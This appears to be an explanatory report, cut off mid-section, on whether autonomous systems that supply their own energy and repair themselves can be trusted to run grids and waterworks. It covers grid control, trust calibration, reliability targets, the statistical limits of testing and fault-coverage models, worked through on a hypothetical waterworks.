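# Whether autonomous systems that manage their own energy supply and repair can be trusted with critical infrastructure

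## What these systems are and what trusting one would mean

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss quickly endangers life or the economy, such as electricity, water, communications and hospitals. Automatic devices have long helped run them. Some installations now also generate and store their own electricity, find their own faults and bring themselves back into service. Engineers have proposed letting such systems run power grids, waterworks and data centres with few or no people involved. Judging these proposals requires knowing what machines already do unaided and what people still do. The power grid is the place to start because most other services depend on it and its operators have long divided the work between machines and people according to how quickly it must be done.

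### How operators keep a grid running

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so at every moment generators must produce what customers are using, plus losses. The grid's frequency, nominally 50 or 60 cycles per second depending on the country, shows how well the two match. It drops when demand exceeds supply, because the spinning generators slow slightly, and rises when supply exceeds demand. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, says reliable operation depends on holding frequency within narrow bounds around its scheduled value. If frequency moves too far outside those bounds, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and a shortage can become a blackout.

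Suppose a short circuit knocks out a large generator. Protection, the devices that automatically disconnect faulty equipment, acts first, typically within tens of milliseconds to a few tenths of a second. The rest of the grid is now short of power, and its frequency starts to fall. Over the next seconds, primary control stops the fall without any instruction from a control room. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) lists the sources of this control: governors on the remaining generators, which raise output as the machines slow; motors, which draw less power at lower frequency; and other devices that react to local measurements.

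Primary control only stops frequency from falling. Secondary control then restores it over the following minutes, and this is where people become involved. A central computer sends new settings to generators, and a dispatcher makes further adjustments by hand. PS-Wiki's *Secondary Control* (2025), an online reference page that reproduces NERC's definition, notes that some plants, especially hydroelectric ones, respond sooner. Over hours and days, people also decide which power stations should stand ready. Because people act only at these slower stages, they have never been the safeguard against a short circuit, and the open question about autonomy concerns the slower decisions.

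A fault can do damage before anyone has time to respond, so operators have to prepare for it. They follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts are within their limits when they share a flow of 160, with 80 on each. But if one fails, the other has to carry all 160 and overloads. Under the N-1 rule, the operator sends no more than 100 megawatts across the two lines, which leaves at least half their combined capacity unused in normal operation. Control-room software repeats this kind of calculation for many possible losses, thousands on a large grid, and warns the operator which loss would overload which component.

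The margin has limits. Planners examine the loss of single components and of selected pairs, but they usually leave out events such as the destruction of an entire substation, which are rare and hard to model. After one component fails, the grid has no margin left until operators reconfigure the grid.

### Self-supply and self-repair

Two scales describe how self-sufficient a system is. One is self-supply, the system's control over how its energy is generated, stored and used. It ranges from a battery that provides a few minutes of backup power to a site that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running for as long as its fuel or sunlight lasts.

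Self-repair is a system's ability to restore its own function, and the term covers three actions with very different consequences. Restarting clears a fault such as a frozen program or a tripped switch, but does not fix damaged parts. Rerouting around a fault restores service, but leaves the fault in place and uses up spare capacity. Physically mending or replacing the damaged part restores that capacity. A system that reroutes well but cannot mend or replace parts loses spare capacity with every lasting fault until someone repairs it.

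Local power lines show restarting and rerouting in their simplest form. A switch called a recloser cuts the current when it detects a fault, waits briefly and then restores it, which is enough if a branch brushed the line and fell clear. If the fault persists, an automatic isolation scheme can open the switches on either side of the damaged section and feed the healthy sections from a neighbouring line, but a crew still has to repair the wire. Such a line is near the bottom of the self-supply scale because it generates no power.

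Microgrids rank much higher. *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plan* (Jhala, Arnold and colleagues, 2026), a draft prepared for the US Department of Energy, gives the department's definition of a microgrid as a group of electrical loads and generators, within clear electrical boundaries, that acts as a single controllable unit towards the main grid. During an outage, a microgrid can disconnect from the main grid and keep supplying a hospital or a military base from its own generators. The draft also describes microgrids as potentially "self-healing", meaning that they could isolate a faulted section, reroute power and restore supply to the healthy parts. This does not include physical repairs, such as replacing a burnt-out transformer.

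Data centres commonly combine microgrids with battery-backed supplies because, as Jhala and colleagues explain, even a minor flicker in power can cause significant downtime. Operators also have reason to generate their own power because in many places the existing grid cannot deliver what a new site would need. The draft cites an estimate by researchers at Duke University that data centres could add as much as 65 gigawatts to US electricity demand by 2029. The cloud services inside these buildings are good at a limited kind of self-repair. Supervising software restarts a crashed program or starts a copy on another machine, but it has little control over where the electricity comes from, and technicians replace the failed hardware. Across all these systems, people still do nearly all the physical repairs.

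### How far autonomy has gone

The reclosers, isolation schemes, microgrids and self-restarting services just described are in everyday use in late 2026, mostly under written rules and within narrow limits. A grid that runs without operators remains a proposal. The best-known version is *Autonomous Energy Grids* (Kroposki, Dall'Anese and colleagues, 2017), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies. The paper compares the future grid to a driverless car and says that such grids "do not require physical operators".

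Evidence for the idea is still modest in scale. NREL's *Large Scale Experiments Demonstrate Advanced Controls for Autonomous Energy Systems* reports that the laboratory connected more than 100 commercial devices, such as power inverters, to a simulated grid of 10,000 nodes, and that the wider programme has led to commercial products. A field trial with the utility Holy Cross Energy began in 2018 with the first four houses of a development called Basalt Vista. In Blue Planet Energy's *Tomorrow's Power Grid Will Be Autonomous*, the research team says that backup power lasts about two hours in the dead of winter, with the heating on and snow on the solar panels. These results are a reasonable start for a research programme, but they are weak grounds for trusting such a system with a city's grid.

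Much of the newer government work on artificial intelligence and the grid concerns planning. The Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up research with AI, is paying for a grid model under a three-year, $14.2 million award. The designers want the model to process a billion simulations of adding new demand in a day, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. A related tool screens thousands of sites where a data centre might connect (R&D World, *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*). The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on similar connection studies (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). A mistake in such a study can be expensive, but engineers have months to find it.

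Other projects are closer to live operation. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes Genesis-funded tools that support grid operators in real time. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports on a partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that includes work on automating the control of nuclear reactors. This work is research at national laboratories and does not license any system to run a power station.

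The draft microgrid plan is ambitious about the next five to ten years, but Jhala and colleagues state that AI is not replacing microgrid operators. They expect operators to do more monitoring, check the software's decisions and override them when necessary. They also write that the industry has not yet defined a path to certification for such software.

### The case for autonomy and the case against

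Advocates start from the number of devices on the grid, which could grow too large for any dispatcher to instruct. Kroposki and colleagues estimate that control systems for the largest grids handle about 10,000 points today, and that the number could reach hundreds of millions as solar panels, batteries, vehicle chargers and controllable appliances multiply. Kroposki's slides, *Autonomous Energy Systems*, put the number of US households at 128 million. *Autonomous Energy Grids* (2020), a later magazine article, treats at least five controllable devices per home as a reasonable assumption. Together, these figures give at least 640 million devices, excluding those in shops and factories.

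A bigger central computer would not solve the problem either. Nobody knows a way to find the best setting for every device, using an accurate model of how alternating current flows, that stays fast as the grid grows, and the settings would have to be recalculated every second. Kroposki and colleagues therefore divide the grid into cells, each able to manage its own devices. Neighbouring cells exchange messages until they agree on the power crossing their shared boundary. Within each cell, the software repeatedly makes small corrections based on the latest measurements, so it can follow the best settings as conditions change without solving the whole problem again each time.

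The work inside a cell runs at several speeds:

- every 5 to 15 minutes, a central computer in the cell calculates how strongly each device should react to a disturbance;
- every second, or every few tens of seconds, the software updates the target output of each device;
- every 50 to 100 milliseconds, a simple proportional rule corrects the output;
- continuously, the inverters that connect batteries and solar panels follow their targets and, if the cell is on its own, keep its voltage in step.

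A cell with enough generation can keep running after separating from the wider grid. Advocates consider this particularly valuable at remote sites, where the nearest technician may be hours away. They also point out that people make mistakes, especially when tired or flooded with alarms, and that disturbances among thousands of controllable devices can unfold in ways an operator cannot readily predict. Their best argument is that autonomous systems should be compared with a future grid that people try to run by hand, rather than with today's grid. Utility Dive, a trade publication, has reported that within a decade more small energy devices may be joining local networks than any utility control room can manage. Distribution experts told it that if autonomy can't be achieved, the result could be unstable voltage, imbalances between supply and demand, or outages.

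Sceptics can accept these points about speed and numbers and still doubt how a controller would handle rare, severe events. Dealing correctly with a thousand ordinary faults is little evidence that it can handle a storm that cuts its communications and floods two substations in the same hour, and such events are too rare to provide a track record. With a simple rule-based controller, an engineer can at least read the logic and work out what it would do. That may not be possible with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Jhala and colleagues, who favour the technology, acknowledge that deep neural networks can perform impressively while remaining hard to interpret, which raises concerns about accountability and validation.

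Sceptics worry more about shared faults than single ones. The N-1 rule deals mainly with components that fail one at a time. If a million batteries run the same software, one bad update or mistaken assumption can make them all misbehave together, and a reserve made up of more such batteries offers no protection. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Sceptics also worry that operators who mostly watch may come to accept whatever the software recommends, and may lose the practice they would need when it fails. The draft plan itself warns of over-reliance where training and working procedures do not keep up.

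The two cases conflict less than they first appear to. The advocates' numbers show convincingly that machines will have to set the output of individual devices, but not that machines should also decide which district loses power in a shortage. People often have minutes to make that decision, and it involves more than engineering. Common-cause failure threatens ordinary automation too, since a thousand identical relays with the same wrong setting will also fail together. It is a reason to insist on varied equipment and limits to what any one controller can reach, whoever or whatever is in charge. The designers do not claim to have finished. Kroposki and colleagues note that engineers typically analyse the different control speeds separately, and that more work is needed on matters including stability when messages are delayed or lost, cybersecurity, and the links between energy and other services.

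### A waterworks, and what it would mean to trust it

A hypothetical waterworks supplies a town and generates its own electricity from two units, either of which can carry the whole load. Each unit fails on average once per 1,000 running hours and takes an average of 10 hours to repair. When one fails, a controller that monitors both has to detect the fault, disconnect the unit and let the other take the load. It may try a restart. If that doesn't work, it tells a crew which part to replace. The waterworks therefore supplies its own power and handles rerouting and restarts itself, but it relies on people for physical repairs.

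With both units available, its power supply satisfies the N-1 rule for the generators but not for the controller, since there is only one. The supply also fails the rule during each repair, when the town depends on a single unit for about ten hours with no backup. If both units run for all 8,760 hours of a year, the works can expect about seventeen unit failures in that time.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, defines trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a machine, or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, but an operator can trust a device and still not rely on it, for instance when there is no time to switch it on. An attitude is not enough for decisions about infrastructure. For those decisions,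 trust means reliance on a system for a stated function, under stated conditions, that the evidence justifies.

Lee and See's most useful idea here is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Trusting a machine beyond its ability leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and undermined their benefits. At the waterworks, a manager who assumes that the controller will cope with anything may not notice that it has never faced a flood, while one who insists on confirming every switchover by telephone may stop the pumps for half an hour over a fault the controller would have cleared at once.

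Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in its particular functions and modes, which they call functional specificity. They add that well-placed trust changes with the situation because the machine's ability does. Whether the waterworks controller can be trusted therefore has no single answer. With about seventeen unit failures a year, a few years of operation will give a fair record of how well it switches from one unit to the other, but may offer hardly any evidence about what it does when both are down. It may diagnose worn bearings correctly but faults in its own sensors poorly. Even its switching deserves less reliance during a repair, when there is no second unit to switch to.

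The kind of evidence also matters. Lee and See name three grounds on which people trust automation: its performance (what it has done), its process (how it works and whether the method suits the situation), and its purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). A log of successful switchovers is evidence of performance, but it does not show whether the method would still work with a faulty voltage sensor, and it is weak evidence if the town later connects a hospital that the designers did not plan for. The manager could reasonably let the controller switch units unaided and still require a person to decide whether to cut off part of the town's water.

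## How reliable the system must be and what would prove it

A manager who lets the waterworks controller switch units unaided accepts that it will sometimes make mistakes. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often it makes them and how much harm they do. The manager therefore needs a reliability target for each function, and should set it before looking at the controller's record, because it is easy to choose a target that the record already meets.

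### Setting a target for each function

Engineers first list the functions the owner wants to hand over. For each one, they write down what happens if the controller fails to act or acts wrongly, because the harms can differ greatly. For example, failing to restart a stopped generator only prolongs that unit's outage, but restarting it while a technician is working inside may kill someone.

| Function | If the controller fails to act | If it acts wrongly | Tolerable rate |
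|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the load to the other unit | The pumps stop until someone switches by hand | It disconnects the only healthy unit and the pumps stop | One loss of supply in 10 years |
| Restarting a stopped unit | The town depends on one unit for longer | It starts a unit that a technician is repairing | One such start in 100 million hours |
| Telling the crew which part to replace | The crew finds the fault itself | The crew brings the wrong part and loses a few hours | A few errors a year |

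The owner and the regulator have to set the rates in the last column by judging how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the town's storage tank covers short stoppages and the hospital keeps its own reserve. The town could then tolerate losing its supply once in ten years, or 87,600 hours. For a death, the owner might accept at most one chance in 10,000 per year, or one death in about 88 million hours, which the table rounds to one in 100 million.

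The ten-year target also limits how often a switchover may fail. The works can expect about 175 unit failures in ten years, and no more than one of them may stop the pumps. That allowance covers every cause, including a breakdown of the second unit while the first is being repaired, so the controller's mistakes can use up only part of it.

### The measures in use

Utilities usually report reliability as customers experience it. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the total time the average customer is without service in a year, excluding momentary interruptions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes SAIDI with and without major events. As EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* explains, a day counts as a major event when its outage minutes exceed a threshold calculated from the previous five years.

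The index is an average, so it doesn't show how lost service is distributed among customers. In a town of 10,000 customers, it is 18 minutes per customer if 1,000 lose water for three hours or if 50 lose water for two and a half days.

Power supply planners use a different measure, an average of no more than one day of shortage in ten years. They simulate many possible years of weather, demand and breakdowns, and count the days on which generation would fall short. A ten-minute shortage counts the same as a ten-hour one. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) uses this criterion, alongside separate criteria for loss of load, to rate the risk in each part of North America. The criterion covers only generation shortages, so it doesn't count blackouts that start with a fallen line or a faulty controller.

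Engineers use IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, for equipment that protects people. It defines four safety integrity levels, each allowing one-tenth the probability of dangerous failure of the level below.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
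| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

These rates apply to functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. For functions needed less often, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at level 1, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at level 4. Each level applies to a particular safety function, so a controller may meet level 2 for one task and no level for another.

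The town's target of one loss of supply in 87,600 hours is slightly too lenient for level 1. The target for restarting a unit while a technician is working on it is on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

### What present practice achieves

People and existing automatic devices also make mistakes, so an autonomous system should be judged against their present record. US electricity customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). Major events such as Hurricanes Beryl, Helene and Milton accounted for 80% of those hours. Utility Dive, citing the same agency, puts interruptions from all other causes at about two hours in a typical year, so outside major events the average customer has power about 99.98% of the time. In Puerto Rico the equivalent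 figure was 36 hours in 2025, so a system that only matched present performance there would be poor by mainland standards.

Outage hours are a weak test of a controller because they also depend on events it can't prevent, such as a hurricane bringing down lines. A more useful test is how reliably protective devices work. A misoperation occurs when a protective device fails to disconnect faulty equipment or disconnects something it should have left alone. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations expressed as a percentage of all protection operations.

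NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. That is about three a day, and the count was the lowest in five years. More recent regional rates are similar. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, reported 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025.

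NERC links 43% of the 2024 misoperations of these automatic devices to human performance. Incorrect settings accounted for 26%, and mistakes that staff left behind after working on the equipment accounted for another 9%. An autonomous system might avoid some of these errors by checking its own settings, but it might also copy one wrong setting to every device it manages.

If the waterworks controller mishandled 5.6% of its unit failures, the pumps would stop about once a year, ten times as often as the target allows. The grid can tolerate such a rate because it has spare capacity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary disconnections are by far the most common kind of misoperation, and a grid that follows the N-1 rule can lose one healthy line without cutting off anyone's power. Misoperations matter most when something else has already gone wrong. Of the 60 transmission-related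 events that NERC analysed for 2024, 34 involved at least one misoperation.

The generators in the worked example are also more reliable than real ones. Each is out of service for 10 hours in every 1,010, or about 1% of the time. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest annual report, gives a forced outage rate of 9.2% for conventional power stations in 2025, up from the usual 7 to 8%. The forced outage rate is roughly how much of the time a generator is broken down when it should be available.

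Today's reliability record reflects the failures people prevent as well as those they cause, and the prevented failures are harder to count. NERC recorded 42 significant failures of control-room software in 2024, and in 27 of them operators completely lost monitoring or control. Some had mundane causes. An expired licence could cut the link between two control centres, and staff at one organisation set the network's time incorrectly after replacing a failed satellite clock. Yet none of the 42 led to any loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Governors and relays keep working during such a failure, and operators can still telephone power stations. If the same software had been making the decisions, nobody would have been making them until it recovered, and these outages lasted 77 minutes on average over the five years to 2024.

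A comparison of autonomous and human control has to cover each whole arrangement, including any people who take over from the system, and has to be made for the same function under the same conditions. If an autonomous system hands control back to people whenever a storm approaches, only their record will include storms, and the system will look safer than they are even if it is not.

### What a record without failures proves

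Suppose the waterworks runs for *n* hours without a supply failure. If failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). This probability falls to 5% when λn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So if the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would have been more than a 95% chance of at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

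To show that the rate is no higher than one loss in 87,600 hours, the works needs three times that many hours without a loss. That is about 263,000 hours, or 30 years at one site or one year at 30 sites. A year without a loss at one site is still consistent with an average of three losses a year.

Good systems can also fail the test. A supply that exactly meets the target has only a 5% chance of running for the 30 years without a loss. Even a supply ten times better, which fails on average once a century, would fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the works allows for one failure during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the test takes 47 years.

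The required test time grows in proportion to the reliability target, so it soon becomes impractical. Demonstrating even the least strict failure rate in safety integrity level 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years, and each further level takes ten times as long. Demonstrating a rate of one failure per 100 million hours takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate very low rates

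Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which covers aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. A program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, but inputs arrive unpredictably, and occasionally one exposes a fault. If each input has the same small chance *p* of doing so, and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of a failure within *t* hours is about 1 − e^(−Kpt), the same formula that describes random hardware failures.

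Butler and Finelli then take a requirement typical of aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that there is rarely enough money to test more than ten copies of such systems.

Testing can still take impractically long when developers correct each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as the developers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after developers removed 23 faults. Nearly all the testing time would go into finding the last few, and the final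 one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone who has seen a system run for *t* hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give it about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. Ten years without failure at a waterworks would therefore justify only about even odds on the next ten.

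In their approach, the result also depends heavily on what the observer believed before testing. In a simple version of the model, the median time to failure (the time the system has an even chance of surviving) is the observer's initial estimate plus the hours of failure-free testing. An observer who arrives at a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have started with an estimate of 999,000, so the test contributed almost nothing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

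Some software may well fail less than once in 100 million hours, but its owners cannot use testing to distinguish it from software that fails a thousand times as often.

### Whether other evidence can fill the gap

The most practical response is to pool records from many sites. Thirty identical waterworks accumulate as many operating hours in one year as a single one does in 30, so pooling is realistic for the ten-year target. A target of one failure in 100 million hours would require about 34,000 sites running for a year. But pooling is valid only if every hour at every site is equally good evidence about the system that will run tomorrow, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

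Software updates limit how much a system's operating record can prove. Strictly speaking, a changed program is a new program, and an update that removes one fault can introduce another. If the supplier updates the controller every three months, 30 sites never accumulate more than seven and a half years of combined experience with the current version. That is enough to show only that the supply fails no more than once in two and a half years. Engineers need not discard the older record altogether if they have a reason to think the update could not have affected the function in question, for example because it changed only the wording of an alarm.

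The conditions in the record may also be unrepresentative. If each site floods once every 20 years on average, the pooled record will contain one or two floods, and surviving those is weak evidence that the system will survive the next. If the buyer's town lies in a flood plain and the other 30 do not, the record may contain no relevant experience.

Shared faults are the biggest problem with adding up operating time across sites. Thirty copies of the same controller may all depend on a licence that expires on the same day, and their pooled record will be perfect until then. For any cause that strikes every site at once, 30 sites running for a year provide one year of evidence, not 30. Separate sites on a power grid can respond together in this way. Texas RE describes how about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia suddenly disappeared after a lightning arrestor failed on a single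 transmission line. According to the American Public Power Association, data centres caused two reductions of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025. Adding up the separate records of such buildings would not show how often they all drop off together.

Using different software at different sites, or several versions at one site, helps less than one might expect. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three separately written programs vote on each output, each is wrong once in a million inputs, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, the errors coincided far more often than independent errors would, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

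A long test may not expose the overlap either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a misunderstanding they all share makes them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would probably show no joint failure. The engineers might then assume that the versions fail independently and claim a joint failure rate several hundred times lower than the real one.

#### Prior evidence

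Engineers learn about a system from testing, but also from how its developers worked, how simple its design is and how similar products have performed. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that where it can be, developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk. His argument is compatible with Littlewood's view that only modest reliability figures can be justified.

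Suppliers often cite a long record in other plants as evidence of reliability. An operating system that has run for tens of millions of hours may appear to meet safety integrity level 3, which even at its lenient end requires 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. The buyer should ask whether those plants used the same version for the same function. It is just as important to ask whether anyone there would have noticed and reported a failure. If staff restart a frozen computer without recording it, the plant will appear to have a perfect record.

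#### Formal proof

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input, so it avoids the problem of test hours. But it covers only what the specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. Proving a relay's code correct would not prevent the 26% of misoperations that come from incorrect settings. Proof is also far easier for a small program with written rules than for a large learned controller.

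This suggests pairing a complicated controller with a very simple backup. Suppose tests show that the main controller fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, and engineers judge, after a proof and a careful review, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup contains any fault. Even if a faulty backup always failed when needed, the two would fail together in no more than 1 emergency in 100,000. Multiplying the figures is easier to justify here than with two ordinary programs, because whether the backup contains a fault does not depend on which emergency arises. The weakest figure is the 1 in 100, because no experiment has confirmed the engineers' judgement. The calculation also leaves out anything that could disable both devices, such as the failure of a shared power supply.

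#### Accelerated testing and simulation

A hundred computers, each simulating a waterworks at 1,000 times normal speed, would complete 300 million simulated hours in about four months. This would measure the controller's failure rate in the simulated world. If the simulated circuit breakers never stick, or the simulated floods always rise slowly, the controller may perform perfectly there and still fail in the town. Someone also has to decide whether each response was correct, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes much longer than producing the response.

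Speeding up tests on the real equipment works better for functions that are seldom needed, because there are fewer decisions to test for each hour of normal service. Butler and Finelli show that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their aviation requirement. A system that handles one input a day would need only about 1.3 years. They warn that these times are optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to test per input.

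The waterworks controller is a slow system because it faces a unit failure only about once every three weeks. Staff could trip a running unit on purpose every day, with a person standing by to restore the pumps. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than one switchover in 175 goes wrong would take about 525 successful switchovers, or a year and a half of daily trials. The trials would be convincing evidence of how the controller handles clean shutdowns, but not faulty sensors.

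#### Changing what the controller has to do

Butler and Finelli concluded that designers must either relax their requirements to a level that tests can confirm or give up on proving by experiment that a system meets them, and they liked neither choice. Ladkin (2005) is blunter and advises engineers to stop claiming extremely low rates of dangerous failure that nobody can demonstrate.

The waterworks' owner can avoid the most extreme reliability claim, which would require 34,000 years of evidence about the software, by not relying on the controller to keep machines off during repairs. Before starting a repair, the technician opens a switch that physically disconnects the unit's starting circuit, padlocks it open and keeps the key. No command from the controller can then start the machine. The technician may still forget the lock or isolate the wrong unit, but inspectors can check for those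 errors on an ordinary working day. The controller then only has to meet the ten-year target for loss of supply, which 30 similar sites could test in a year if none of them changed the software.

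## How automatic repair changes reliability

The waterworks can lose its supply in two ways. The second generator may break down while the crew is still repairing the first, or the controller may mishandle the first breakdown and stop the pumps even though a working generator is available. Faster repair reduces only the first risk. Engineers compare the two risks with a small probability model.

### The two-unit model

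The supply is always in one of three states: both units working, one working, or supply lost. Each unit fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour, so when both are running, the first failure occurs at a rate of 0.002 per hour, or after 500 hours on average. The town then depends on one unit until the crew finishes the repair, at a rate of 0.1 per hour (ten hours on average), or the remaining unit fails, at 0.001 per hour. One of these happens after 9.9 hours on average, and the repair comes first 100 times out of 101.

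Let T₂ be the average time until the supply is lost, starting with both units working, and T₁ the same time starting with one. Then:

T₂ = 500 + T₁

T₁ = 9.9 + (100/101) × T₂

Substituting the second line into the first gives T₂ = 51,500 hours, nearly six years. This is the mean time to failure, the average time a system runs before it first stops working.

A single generator would last 1,000 hours on average. Two generators would last 1,500 hours without repair, because the first fails after an average of 500 hours and the other lasts another 1,000. With repair, they would last 51,500 hours, so nearly all the benefit of the second generator comes from repairing the first while the second carries the load. At a remote site that can reroute power but has nobody to replace parts, the generators would probably last closer to 1,500 hours.

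For any failure rate λ and repair rate μ, the mean time to failure is (3λ + μ)/2λ². Because μ is much larger than λ here, doubling the speed of repair nearly doubles the mean time to failure, to 101,500 hours. Automatic restarts can have about the same effect. If half of all failures cleared after a six-minute restart and the rest still took ten hours to repair, the mean time to failure would be about 101,000 hours. Even a perfect controller cannot meet the ten-year target of 87,600 hours with ten-hour repairs, because the target requires an average repair time below six hours.

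These results depend on some generous assumptions. One is that the surviving generator is no more likely to fail when it carries the whole load. If it failed twice as often, the mean time to failure would drop to 26,000 hours. Another is that the crew starts work at once. *Bayesian modeling of repairable systems with imperfect coverage and delayed detection dynamics* (2025) treats fault detection as a separate phase of the repair process. If news of a failure at the waterworks took ten hours on average to reach the crew, that delay alone would reduce the mean time to failure to about 26,400 hours.

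### Why detection can matter more than speed

In 1969 Bouricius and colleagues, who were studying self-repairing computers at IBM, introduced the term coverage for the probability that an automatic system detects a fault and handles it correctly when one occurs. *Reliability calculation of a parallel redundant system* illustrates this with a pair of fans, either of which is enough to keep the system running. If one fan fails and the failure is covered, the other takes the load, but if the failure is uncovered, the whole system fails at once, even though the second fan still works.

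Adding coverage, *c*, to the waterworks model changes only the first equation:

T₂ = 500 + *c* × T₁

With 95% coverage, the mean time to failure falls from 51,500 hours to about 8,600. Doubling the repair speed raises it only to about 9,200, whereas improving coverage to 99% raises it to about 25,700.

If the controller correctly handles 95% of unit failures (95% coverage), it mishandles five out of every 100. In roughly one more case, the second unit fails during the ten-hour repair. Together these cause about six losses of supply per 100 failures. Halving the repair time would prevent only half a loss, while raising coverage to 99% would prevent four.

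| Arrangement | Ten-hour repair | Five-hour repair | Instant repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect coverage | 51,500 hours | 101,500 hours | No limit |
| 99% coverage | 25,700 hours | 33,800 hours | 50,000 hours |
| 95% coverage | 8,600 hours | 9,200 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Perfect coverage, 5% of failures shared | 14,800 hours | 17,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

The last column gives the most that faster repair could achieve. At 95% coverage, the average could not exceed 10,000 hours even if a crew repaired every generator instantly. At 99% coverage, the chance that the controller mishandles a failure is about equal to the chance of a second failure during a repair, and above that level faster repair is again worth paying for. An owner can decide whether to improve detection or repair by comparing these two probabilities.

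Meeting the ten-year target requires both fast repairs and a controller that rarely mishandles unit failures. If repairs take five hours, breakdowns during repair account for most of the system failures the target allows, so the controller can mishandle no more than about one unit failure in 1,260. If repairs take two hours, the limit is about one in 270.

The mean time to failure doesn't measure how long the town goes without power after a failure. When a failure is uncovered, meaning the automatic system doesn't recover from it, there is usually a healthy generator sitting idle. Someone who knows the plant can connect it by hand, perhaps before the storage tank runs low, but this isn't possible if both generators have broken down. An owner with staff on site may therefore be able to tolerate more uncovered failures than the owner of an unattended plant.

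#### Measuring coverage

Coverage, the probability that a system recovers from a fault, is harder to measure than repair time because it depends on which faults occur. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, developed separate models for permanent, intermittent and transient errors, and for events that interfere with recovery. For example, a controller may respond well when a generator stops completely but badly when it repeatedly cuts out and restarts.

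Suppose 98% of failures at the waterworks are clean shutdowns and the other 2% involve a misleading sensor. If the controller handles 99.9% of the shutdowns but only half of the sensor faults, it handles 98.9% of all failures. Staff who tested it only by tripping a healthy unit would measure 99.9% and calculate a mean time to failure of 46,800 hours, instead of the true figure of about 24,500. Sensor faults account for about nine-tenths of the controller's mistakes, so tests should include them much more often than they occur in operation.

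### Failures that both units share

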